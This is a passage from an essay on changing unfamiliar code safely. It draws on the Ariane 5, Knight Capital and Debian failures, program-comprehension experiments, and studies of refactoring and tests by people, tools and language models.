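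### Which tests would have stopped the launch

Tests that replayed Ariane 4 flights would have passed, even if they covered years of successful launches, but an error bound from one set of inputs may not hold for another. Comparing the old software with the new on the new trajectory would not have helped either. The two were practically the same, so both would almost certainly have shut down, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

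Testers could have found the fault by running the software on Ariane 5's trajectory. They would have recognized a shutdown in flight as a failure without understanding the program or having an old version to compare it with. The Board concluded that the supplier could have run this test on the ground, with a turntable and simulated signals, and that it would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the fault exactly.

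The test didn't happen because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The engineers ran many simulations of complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real units. They had originally planned to include the units and changed their minds in 1992. The Board accepted their technical arguments about precision and timing, but thought it would have been better to give up some precision and test the real units.

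A programmer who explored the conversion as Feathers explores `formatText` might have tried 32,768 and recorded that the computer shuts down. That test would have passed on both rockets. It would have been a useful warning only if somebody had read it and checked how large the variable would get on the new flight path. The Board similarly recommended that engineers list the assumptions in the code about the values it would receive and compare them with the limits of the equipment.

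### Knight Capital: dormant code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its failure and recounted the history in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's request was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, its programmers moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code. They didn't test Power Peg afterward, so nobody knew that it would no longer stop sending orders once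 a request was filled.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched the old code on. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

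The exchange's program began on August 1. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that they had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The loss works out at about $10 million a minute. It brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

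Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

While the orders were going out, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and all seven servers began running Power Peg too. Being able to reverse a change therefore doesn't always make it safe to try. The old code had been harmless only as long as nobody set the flag. Restoring it while orders still used the flag in its new sense created a combination that Knight had never run on purpose.

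### A test that Knight could have had

An ordinary characterization test would have helped most clearly in the Knight case. The test would give Power Peg an order for 100 shares, report that 100 had traded, and record that it sent no more orders. If Knight had written this test while Power Peg was in use, the test would have failed in 2005, as soon as the programmers moved the code that counted traded shares. The SEC likewise concluded that retesting Power Peg then could have revealed the fault. However, Knight would have had to keep the test for two years after it stopped using Power Peg and no longer had a reason to care about it. A team that writes tests only for the code it is about to change, as Feathers recommends, could easily have left Power Peg out.

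By 2012, no test of the new code would have caught the mistake, because the code worked but was missing from one server. A second technician could have found this by checking which version each server was running. Knight could also have limited the damage by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which the SEC criticized it for not doing. Neither check required any knowledge of Power Peg.

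### Would it have been safer to leave the code alone?

The Debian case is the best argument for leaving unfamiliar code alone. If Roeckx had kept both lines, the keys would have been secure and Valgrind would have kept issuing warnings. Those warnings were a problem, though. One commenter under Cox's article points out that programmers can't use a tool to find real errors if it reports too many false ones, and that a memory error in OpenSSL might let an attacker take over a computer. Using the PURIFY option would have prevented many of the warnings without changing the first of the two lines.

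Ariane 5 is evidence against the same advice. The engineers left the alignment function as it was, and its failure destroyed the rocket. They had changed the flight path, but a rule against touching code doesn't cover changes to its surroundings. Chesterton's rule does better here than its popular versions. Anyone who looked up why the function ran after lift-off would have learned that Ariane 5 didn't need it, and the rule would then have allowed them to switch it off. The Board recommended doing that, and added that no software should run in flight unless the rocket needs it.

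Knight erred both in leaving old code alone and in changing code. Leaving Power Peg in place seemed harmless for nine years, but deleting it in 2003 would have prevented the disaster. The firm also changed the code around it without checking what the change did. In 2012, Knight's programmers knew that Power Peg was obsolete and had decided to delete it, so they had met Chesterton's condition before they made their most expensive mistake.

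People in these cases mostly lacked understanding-why. The Ariane engineers didn't know how the variable would behave on a faster rocket, and Knight's programmers didn't know what moving the counting would do to Power Peg. Debian is a less clear example because Roeckx not only couldn't predict the effect of deleting the first line but was also mistaken about what the line was for. In all three cases, a single experiment could have given somebody the missing answer, though it is easier to see which experiment to run in hindsight.

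### What accident reports leave out

All three cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often changing unfamiliar code leads to disaster, or to judge whether leaving it alone is safer on average. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, such as that code is safe if nobody edits it.

Suppose programmers make a million changes, 700,000 of them without understanding the code, and 1 change in 100,000 causes a disaster whether or not the programmer understood it. We should then expect ten disasters, seven of them after changes by people who didn't understand the code. Someone who read only the ten accident reports would find ignorance in most of them and might blame it, even though it made no difference. To work out the risk of an uninformed change, they would need

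P(disaster | uninformed) = P(uninformed | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(uninformed)

Accident reports help with only the first term on the right. The other two depend on how many changes people make and how many of those they understand, including changes that nobody investigates. The bias can also run the other way if companies give their riskiest changes to the programmers who know the code best, because those programmers will then appear in more accident reports than their share of the work would suggest.

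Decisions to leave code alone are even harder to count, because almost none leave a record. Every programmer who reads past a strange line without editing it has made one.

Investigators also work backward from the failure, as the Ariane Board did when it traced events from the rocket's destruction toward the first cause, so they will nearly always find a test that somebody could have run. The Board acknowledges that reviewers on a project of this size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. It doesn't say how many other tests the engineers skipped without harm, which we would need to know to judge how careless it was to skip this one.

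Faults without obvious effects are less likely to be reported. Knight's losses were obvious, but Debian's weak keys went unexplained for almost 20 months, even though at least two groups had noticed duplicates. If Bello had not needed so many prime numbers, the fault might have lasted much longer. Some similar faults have presumably never been found, so a collection of known disasters probably overrepresents sudden, expensive failures relative to slow ones.

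## Experiments with programmers changing unfamiliar code

Since the 1980s, researchers have watched programmers modify code they had never seen, mostly to learn how much of a program people need to understand. Accident reports cover only the changes that failed, but researchers running an experiment also see the ones that succeed. They can also find out what each programmer knew beforehand.

### Tracing data through a whole program

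The result that most favors understanding code before changing it comes from Littman, Pinto and colleagues, in *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987, first presented in 1986). They videotaped experienced programmers enhancing a program that managed a personnel database. Some programmers used a systematic strategy, tracing the flow of data to learn how the whole program behaved. Others used an as-needed strategy, looking for the parts they would have to change and reading little else. Only the systematic programmers learned how the parts affected one another, and only their changes worked.

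The systematic programmers learned something close to understanding-why. But the programmers chose their own strategies, so the better ones may simply have preferred to read more. The program also had only 200 lines, according to Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, and a patient person can read that much in full.

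In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), Letovsky and Soloway, two members of the same team, describe in detail how partial reading leads to mistakes. They videotaped six professionals adding a command to a personnel database program of about 300 lines. The command had to restore a record the user had deleted earlier in the session. Three of the six finished in the 90 minutes allowed.

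The programmers had trouble with lines that worked together but were far apart in the program. For example, the code for deleting a record ended with `IREC = 0`. The documentation said that IREC held the position of the current record, or 0 if no such record existed. But the line was there to stop the program from reusing the record the user had just deleted. To save time, the program reused the previous command's record when the user entered the same name again.

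Four of the six reacted visibly to this line. One followed the data through the program until he found out what the line did. A more experienced programmer decided at once that the 0 meant the record no longer existed. This was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program searched the database unnecessarily whenever someone restored a record right after deleting it.

Another programmer copied a line that added 1 to a count of changes. The program used this count only to decide whether to save the database at the end of the session. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so he should have subtracted 1. His version would sometimes save a database that had not changed.

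Characterization tests would not have caught either mistake. Both were in a new command, so the old program had no output to compare against. Even a test written for the new command would have passed if it checked only the records, because both mistakes wasted time without damaging any data.

Tests could have been more useful to someone who removed `IREC = 0` because it looked pointless. A test that deleted a record and then asked for the same name would probably have failed. But a tester who tried one command at a time would have missed the problem, and random commands would seldom have found it, because in a database of 200 people only one in 200 would name the person just deleted. Someone who knew what the line was for would have thought of the right test immediately.

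Letovsky and Soloway also found a line that had no effect, because it gave a variable the value it already had. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed. Letovsky and Soloway conclude that readers tend to assume every piece of code does something essential, so maintainers keep adding code and seldom remove any. Chesterton recommends much the same assumption, but this line had no purpose. Deleting it and running the program would have quickly given the programmers reason to suspect that.

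### Reading only what the task seems to need

*Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) reported a similar experiment with a 636-line program that formatted text. The program had 39 procedures and functions, named pieces of code that a program can run when needed. Twelve experienced programmers each made one of four changes, such as centering the headers and footers. They asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time and explained their thinking aloud.

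None of the programmers tried to understand the whole program. On average, they looked at a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the lines. They never came across 24% of the procedures and functions, even as names in other code. They relied heavily on guesses. One guessed that a procedure for printing headers existed and added, "I'm not sure where it's called from? And I don't really care?" Another inferred how it worked from the procedure for footers, because "you like to believe other programmers are rational".

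The programmers generally did well, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson write that the programmers would have noticed most of these immediately if they could have tested their changes on a computer. This is an informed judgment, since nobody in the experiment ran the modified programs and the paper gives no count of the interactions that testing would have revealed.

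If they are right, tests can replace some kinds of understanding more easily than others. A programmer would still need to understand the code being edited, but could ignore most of the rest and use failing tests to find any distant parts that the change affects. The programmer would then need to understand whatever those failures revealed. In the experiment, everyone studied the code they had to change.

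This approach depends on tests that exercise the distant parts. A programmer who centers a footer will probably print a page and look at it, but may not try a page with an unusually long title. Someone who has never seen a quarter of the procedures may also struggle to tell whether the tests cover them.

### Programmers who could run the code

Karahasanović and colleagues provide a partial check on this idea, because their participants could run the program. They gave 38 computer science students a library system with 3,600 lines of Java. The students had to remove book numbers (ISBNs) from the whole system and then add borrowers' email addresses. They also received test examples and pictures of the correct results.

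Twenty-two students first tried to get an overview by reading the code or documentation or by running the program, and the researchers classified them as systematic. The other 16 started on the changes without doing this.

| | Got an overview first | Started on the changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISBN task correct | 82% | 62% |
| Email task correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both tasks correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time for ISBN task | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
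| Median time for email task | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Median time for both | 112 minutes | 107 minutes |

The students who got an overview took longer on the first task but less time on the second, so the reading seems to have added almost no time overall. Half of the students who skipped it got at least one task wrong, even though they could run the program and knew what the result should look like.

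This is weaker evidence for understanding than it appears. The students chose their own strategies, as in the experiment by Littman and his colleagues. The gap is also small for a group this size. Of the 22 systematic students, 16 completed both tasks correctly, compared with 8 of the other 16. If the strategy made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. Trying out a program by hand is also a poor substitute for a large set of automated tests.

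One student used a shortcut that worked well for the first task. He deleted the ISBN field, used the resulting compiler errors to find much of the code that referred to it, and then went through the program's windows to find the remaining references. But a compiler can only report code that refers to something missing, so he could not have used this shortcut to find which windows should show an email address.

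### Giving people ready-made tests

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, with 97 participants in total, that compared people who wrote tests by hand with people who had help from a tool called EvoSuite. The tool generates inputs, runs the code on them and records the results as the expected ones, much as Feathers does by hand. EvoSuite increased code coverage by up to 300%, but its users did not find measurably more bugs.

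This is unsurprising, because tests that record current behavior record the bugs too. The participants were looking for bugs already in the code, so their results are weak evidence about whether the same tests would help people avoid adding new ones. The experiments show that giving people many more tests doesn't necessarily help them judge what a program should do.

### How the goal and the size of the program matter

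Programmers don't always use the same strategy. Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, followed one software engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks, watched him work for half an hour, and usually asked him to draw a map of the system as he understood it.

When he fixed bugs, the engineer tried to understand only the code he needed for the current problem. He relied mainly on reading that code and running simulations, and tended to forget what he had learned once he moved on. When he added a feature, he spent much more time learning how the system's features worked together. He read documents, talked to people and wrote specifications, because he believed the new feature might otherwise interfere with existing ones. Singer and Lethbridge conclude that a programmer's strategy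 depends more on the goal than on the type of programmer.

We can't tell from one engineer how common this is, but his choices make sense given what tests can do. A programmer fixing a bug can use the old version as the oracle for nearly everything, but when adding a feature can use it only to check whether the feature has disturbed something else.

People may also build a broader understanding by working on the same code repeatedly. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck studied 30 professionals working on programs of about 800 lines. On average, they opened 75% of the files during a half-hour study period. About a week later, they opened 46% during one change and 39% during another. Corritore and Wiedenbeck conclude that programmers gradually form a broad view of a program, even if each change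 requires only part of it. However, the study recorded which files people opened, which doesn't show whether they understood them. The study period also encouraged people to explore more than they might have at work.

*Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987) describes careful line-by-line reading as appropriate for a program of 20 lines but obviously impossible for one of a million. Its own "large" program had about 9,000 lines. In their 1995 survey of the experiments, *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one that used more than 40,000 lines, and most used fewer than 900. Some later studies have used larger programs. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues describe 13 developers who spent three hours studying the design of a 54,000-line program.

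In a program of that size, programmers have to choose which parts to read, and they often choose badly. *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* describes developers who spent 70 minutes fixing and extending an unfamiliar program. Their searches for relevant code often failed because they relied on limited and misleading clues. A failing test can be a better clue because it shows that the change affected something, although it doesn't always show where the fault is.

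### Code written with AI help

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants (most often GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT) and others without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without using AI. Forty of them worked on code written with AI help, and 35 on code written without it.

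The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the other code, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code, measured by an automated score and test coverage, also did not differ significantly.

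These results don't show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. At the slow end of the interval, changing the AI-assisted code would take about 22% longer than the other group's median time. The researchers' plan, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), set a target of 256 participants. The second phase had 75, which the researchers calculated gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Almost half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sessions, so many of the times are people's own estimates.

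The experiment also provides limited evidence about safety, because Borg and colleagues measured how long people took to succeed without measuring how often they failed. They excluded solutions that failed their acceptance tests, which check whether a program does what the task requires. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If confusing code made people more likely to give up, the results would make that code look easier to change than it was.

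The data come from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents became common. The researchers saw no participant give the whole first task to an autonomous agent. Even the participants who relied most on AI guided its work and could inspect the code as it developed. The same may not be true of code that an agent writes today.

In both groups, second-phase participants worked on code a stranger had written, so the experiment could not measure comprehension debt, the gap between the code a team owns and the code its members can explain. To measure it, researchers would have to test the people who had used the AI.

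*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, were asked to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterward, the AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who mostly had it write the code, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference.

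This is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it. But the quiz was about a library, and nobody had to change the code later, so the experiment doesn't show whether a programmer with a lower score would make more mistakes if good tests were available.

People may also not realize they need more tests. Borg and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

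### Varying tests and understanding separately

None of these experiments varied both the tests and the programmers' understanding. Littman and his colleagues compared people who understood a program with people who didn't, but let them choose how much to read. Fraser and his colleagues gave some people more tests, but didn't vary how well people understood the code. Borg and his colleagues used the same acceptance tests for everyone.

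Researchers could test whether characterization tests can replace understanding by randomly dividing programmers into four groups. Two groups would first spend a few hours learning how the program works by changing lines and predicting the effects. The other two would spend the same time on an unrelated program, so that everyone had equal practice. One group from each pair would then receive a strong set of characterization tests. Everyone would make the same changes to the program, and the researchers would check for faults using tests the participants had not seen.

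Suppose these were the shares of people who introduced a fault:

| | No tests provided | Characterization tests provided |
|---|---|---|
| Had not studied the program | 50% | 20% |
| Had studied the program | 20% | 15% |

With these invented figures, studying the program lowers the failure rate by 30 percentage points when there are no tests but by only 5 points when there are, so tests would have replaced most of the benefit of understanding. If the last figure were 2% instead of 15%, understanding would still prevent most of the failures that the tests missed.

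The experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point difference between those two benefits, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.25² ≈ 88 people

That makes 352 people. Borg and colleagues had 449 volunteers, and about a third of them finished. At the same rate, this experiment would need more than 1,000 volunteers.

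The experiment would also need several kinds of change, because how much characterization tests help probably depends on the task. They should help most with a refactoring, less with a new feature such as the restore command, and least with a mistake that leaves every tested output the same. Using code written by a coding agent would make the experiment more relevant to current practice, especially if nobody had studied the code before the participants received it.

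## Measurements of refactoring: how often behavior changes while tests pass

Researchers can measure whether a refactoring preserved a program's behavior more easily than they can measure what the programmer understood. They have examined thousands of refactorings by people, conventional tools and, more recently, language models. Some also counted the unintended changes that existing tests missed.

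### What happens in real projects

Programmers use the word "refactoring" loosely, which makes refactoring harder to measure. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) studied the practice at Microsoft through a survey, interviews and the history of the company's code. The survey went to 1,290 engineers who had used the word to describe their own changes. *Appendix to A Field Study of Refactoring Rationale, Benefits, and Challenges* reproduces it. The engineers' definitions were often looser than Fowler's, so a search for "refactoring" in a project's history will find some changes that were meant to alter the program's behavior.

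In the same study, Kim and colleagues compared defects reported after release in the quarter of compiled files that engineers had refactored most often with those in other modified files. Defects fell by 12.2% more in the heavily refactored files. This suggests that refactoring was fairly safe there, but the engineers chose which files to refactor, and they may have chosen files they knew well or that had good tests.

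Results from open-source projects are less reassuring. Kim, Cai and Kim (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Role of API-Level Refactorings during Software Evolution*, examined 26,523 revisions of three projects and found more bug fixes after refactorings that changed how other code calls a method. Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues (2012), in *When Does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, examined about 15,000 refactorings in three Java systems. Some kinds seemed mostly harmless, but bugs often followed refactorings that moved code between a class and its subclasses. They linked bugs to refactorings by tracing the lines changed in each bug fix back to their previous edit, which can wrongly implicate a refactoring that only moved an old mistake. The result is still plausible, because a programmer who edits one class may not notice that the edit affects a subclass elsewhere.

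Tests often can't catch such mistakes because they never run the code. Rachatasumrit and Kim (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, examined the histories of open-source Java projects and found that existing tests covered only 22% of the refactored code, so a passing test suite gave no evidence about the other 78%. Refactoring was also involved in about half of the test failures they found. These figures describe a few projects from more than a decade ago, but they support Feathers's advice to write tests for the code one is about to change, even if the project already has tests.

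### Automatic deletion of unused code

Deleting code that nobody uses should also leave a program's behavior unchanged. Google and Meta have both automated this with tools that search for evidence of use without determining why anyone wrote the code.

Google's tool, described in *Sensenmann: Code Deletion at Scale* (2023), uses logs of which programs have run and records of which libraries each program depends on. If a program has not run for a long time and nothing else needs its code, the tool proposes a deletion for an engineer to review. Tests are also programs that run regularly, so an otherwise unused library with a test would always look active. The tool therefore treats a library and its test as a unit and can delete both. By 2023, it had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

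Some of its proposals would have been mistakes, because programmers keep some example programs only for others to read, and other programs run where Google cannot collect logs. Engineers put these programs on a list of exceptions.

*Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) describes a similar system that combines a map of the references between pieces of code with records of what people and programs use. The system has deleted more than 100 million lines of code. It makes many deletions automatically and sends the cases it cannot resolve to engineers.

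These systems work much like Microsoft's scream test, except that they check the logs before removing anything. They show that companies can delete a great deal of code without working out why it was designed that way. The method would probably have found Knight Capital's unused Power Peg. But the number of deleted lines doesn't measure how many deletions were mistakes, and logs that cover one year will miss a program needed only every second year.

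### Tools that follow fixed rules

Many code editors can refactor code automatically, using fixed rules to decide when a change is safe. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, checked one such tool, Rope, on a text-processing library. A programmer with ten years of experience reviewed 217 refactorings that Rope had completed without reporting a problem, and judged that 64 of them changed the program's behavior.

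In one case, the program defined a list type, `WordList`, whose `append` method converted each added string into a `Word`. Its `extend` method added several items by calling `append` for each. Rope was asked to replace calls to `extend` with the method's contents, and it deleted the method. The program still ran because `WordList` then used the `extend` method of ordinary Python lists. That method doesn't convert anything, so the list filled up with plain strings. A test that only counted the items would have passed.

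Oliveira and his colleagues traced the 64 cases to 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the bugs. Fifty-two of the 64 cases came from a single kind of refactoring. The researchers did not find similar problems in three other editors, so 64 out of 217 is not a typical error rate for refactoring tools.

They also had GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model, judge the same edits. It flagged all 64, along with 133 of the 153 that the programmer considered safe, so its warnings don't help much in deciding which edits to reject. Some of its objections were technically correct. One was that a subclass might override a newly extracted method, which is the danger Feathers overlooked in his C++ example. The programmer had seen no such subclass in the edit and assumed there was none. Someone with access to the whole project could have checked. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring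 Correctness Detection* (2026) notes that human reviewers face the same difficulty when they see only the edited lines.

### Differential fuzzing

A more direct method is to run the old and new versions on many generated inputs and compare the results. This is differential testing, or differential fuzzing when a program called a fuzzer generates the inputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses differential fuzzing to measure how often language models change the code's behavior when they refactor it.

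The researchers took 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises. They asked six models to make each program faster and, separately, to make it simpler, which produced 4,368 refactorings. They told the models to return a program unchanged if the models could not improve it safely. They discarded 830 results that failed to compile or took too long to run, leaving 3,538. They then ran each refactored function on 2,000 generated inputs and each refactored complete program on 1,000, and counted its behavior as changed if any output differed from the original's.

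By this measure, 933 refactorings changed behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. Simplifying a program changed its behavior about as often as speeding it up did.

The exercises came with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 changed programs passed all of them. The tests therefore caught 78% of the bad refactorings. A programmer would more likely want to know how many of the refactorings that pass are bad. We can calculate this if we assume that the refactorings that matched the original on every generated input also passed the tests:

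202 / (202 + 3,538 − 933) = 7.2%

| Collection | Tests per program | Refactorings that changed behavior | Share of passing refactorings that changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 7.7 | 22.1% | 5.6% |
| MBPP (short functions) | 3.0 | 25.3% | 6.8% |
| APPS (complete programs) | 21.2 | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| All three | | 26.4% | 7.2% |

The tests thus reduced the risk of a behavior change from about one in four to one in fourteen. Someone who accepted ten refactorings that passed the tests would still have about a 53% chance of changing the program's behavior at least once, if the risks were independent. The number of tests was a poor guide to how well they caught changes. APPS had seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the changes.

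Fuzzing counts a program that differs on one strange input the same as a program that is wrong every time. It can also miss differences, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to real use because the fuzzer's inputs are not a sample of what users enter.

Generating sensible inputs is also difficult, as the random strings for `formatText` showed. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write a small program that generates valid inputs. For instance, a binary search only works on a sorted list, so the generator supplies sorted lists, sometimes with a target number that isn't in the list. The fuzzer favors inputs that reach new parts of either version. Only 8 of 459,000 inputs made the original program fail. The tool compares printed output and returned values but not side effects, so it would miss a refactoring that stopped a program from saving a file.

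The six models in the refactoring experiment were GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, and five small models with between 13 and 32 billion parameters. They had to answer in one attempt, without running the code. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a current coding agent would do, but the comparison between tests and fuzzing is still useful because it depends on the tests as well as on the models.

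### Newer models and whole repositories

Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes on short pieces of code. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 pieces of Java code more readable, then to do the same with its own output, for five rounds in all. Of the 230 pieces, 154 had tests. Of 59,489 test runs, 1,070 (1.8%) failed, some of them before any refactoring. Each round lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point. The failures typically involved unusual cases, such as empty input.

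Peitek and his colleagues counted tests, while Dristi and Dwyer counted refactorings, so their figures are not directly comparable. If 100 refactored programs have 20 tests each, and 20 of the programs fail one test each, then 1% of the tests fail but 20% of the refactorings changed behavior.

Another way to improve the pass rate is to let the model try again. Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) tested this in *RefactorAssist* on 10 open-source Java projects. They started with StarCoder2, an older model whose refactorings passed their tests 68.4% of the time. Simple automatic repairs, such as restoring deleted import lines and missing brackets, raised this to 80.3%, so more than a third of the failures were crude mistakes that a compiler could usually have caught. The researchers then gave a model the error messages and the list of edits, and let it try up to ten times to fix each remaining failure.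 In the best version, 94.2% of the refactorings passed.

That is a useful gain, but the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to judge them, so some repairs may have fixed only what those tests checked. Checking the repairs with new tests or differential fuzzing could show how many, and would be a good next experiment.

Larger refactorings are much harder. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collected 1,099 refactorings that programmers had made in 18 Java projects. An agent using GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 39.4% of the 177 that combined several steps, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. To succeed, the agent had to pass the project's tests and make the requested kind of change, so some of its failures may have preserved behavior. The same model scored 75% on the whole benchmark, according to *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026).

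Thillen and his colleagues gave agents 100 large refactorings from public projects in six programming languages. The original programmers had edited an average of 92 files per refactoring, and each project had about 1,600 tests. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 finished 76% of the tasks without a major test regression, compared with 47% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 43% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

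Even 76% may overstate how often behavior stayed the same. The researchers ran the tests five times on the project before the programmers' refactoring and five times after it. They passed an agent's version if it had no more failing tests, and no fewer passing ones, than the worst of those runs. This keeps unreliable tests from counting against the agent, but an agent could break one test, fix another and still pass.

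GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got better results. The researchers attribute this to its separate, targeted edits, whereas Claude often replaced text throughout the project without checking each instance. This suggests that careful editing can matter more than frequent testing, though a comparison of two models on 100 tasks doesn't show that running tests is unhelpful.

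*REFINE* (2026) checked 1,350 refactorings by three models, including Google's Gemini 3.1, without running the code. It looked for warning signs such as altered method signatures or missing error handling. Between 81.8% and 90.0% of the refactorings passed one of the main checks, depending on the model. The most common failure was the loss of calls that make a program or test report an error. This is particularly worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because a test that has lost its assertion will pass whatever the code does. Passing these checks doesn't establish that behavior is the same, and a refactoring that fails one may still be correct.

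Companies have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the best agents at the end of 2026 probably fail less often than these rates suggest. The advantage of checking more inputs than the existing tests cover should last longer.

### When models write the tests

A team with no tests might ask a model to write them before refactoring. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking separately who chose the input for such tests and who decided what the output should be. In Feathers's method, a programmer chooses the input and the old program supplies the output. A model that writes a complete test supplies both, and can get the output wrong.

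Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, measured how often this happens. They asked eight models to write tests for short Java and Python programs, and kept only the programs that passed all of a model's tests. They then edited each program and asked the same model, in a new session, to write tests for the edited version. Some edits changed the program's behavior by altering one line, while others, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty branch, preserved it.

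One program counted the distinct strings in a list. The researchers altered it to ignore the last string, and GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten different strings and expected 10. The altered program printed 9, so the test failed. On average, 66.5% of the new tests passed after edits that changed behavior, compared with 78.9% after edits that did not. Of the 23,977 tests that failed after a behavior-changing edit, 23,737 passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session.

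Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training data and overlook small changes in the code. That may be right, but a model could also have inferred the program's purpose and given the answer it was meant to produce. That answer would be useful for finding bugs, but a characterization test is supposed to record the code's actual result, which is 9.

The fall from 100% to 78.9% after harmless edits also overstates the effect of those edits, because the researchers selected programs on which the model's first attempt was perfect. A second attempt at the same unedited program would probably have scored below 100% too. For example, the researchers had to run Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,155 Python programs to get enough perfect results. The 12-point gap between the two kinds of edit is better evidence that real changes cause model errors.

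Neither percentage measures how often old tests would fail after a change, because the models wrote new tests each time. But the experiment shows why a team should keep its old tests. After a harmless edit, only 18% of the original tests were matched by a new test that ran the same lines, and the new tests covered less of the code. A team that regenerates its tests after every refactoring also loses its record of the old behavior, which was the reason for having the tests.

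The wrong answers are easy to fix. The model can propose inputs, and the team can run the old program to get the expected outputs. This guarantees that the tests pass at first and that they record any bug the inputs reveal. Zhao and colleagues found that models can also record bugs when they guess the outputs themselves. It is hard to predict whether a model's guess will follow the code or the program's apparent purpose, so a person needs to examine a failing test before anyone changes the test or the code.

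Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, describe a team that went through the whole process on part of a commercial web application, about 19,000 lines with almost no tests. AI models wrote 382 tests in hours, which the researchers say would have taken people weeks. If a test failed on the existing code, the models had a few chances to fix it, and the team deleted it if it still failed. Tests that failed because they had exposed a real bug would have been deleted too.

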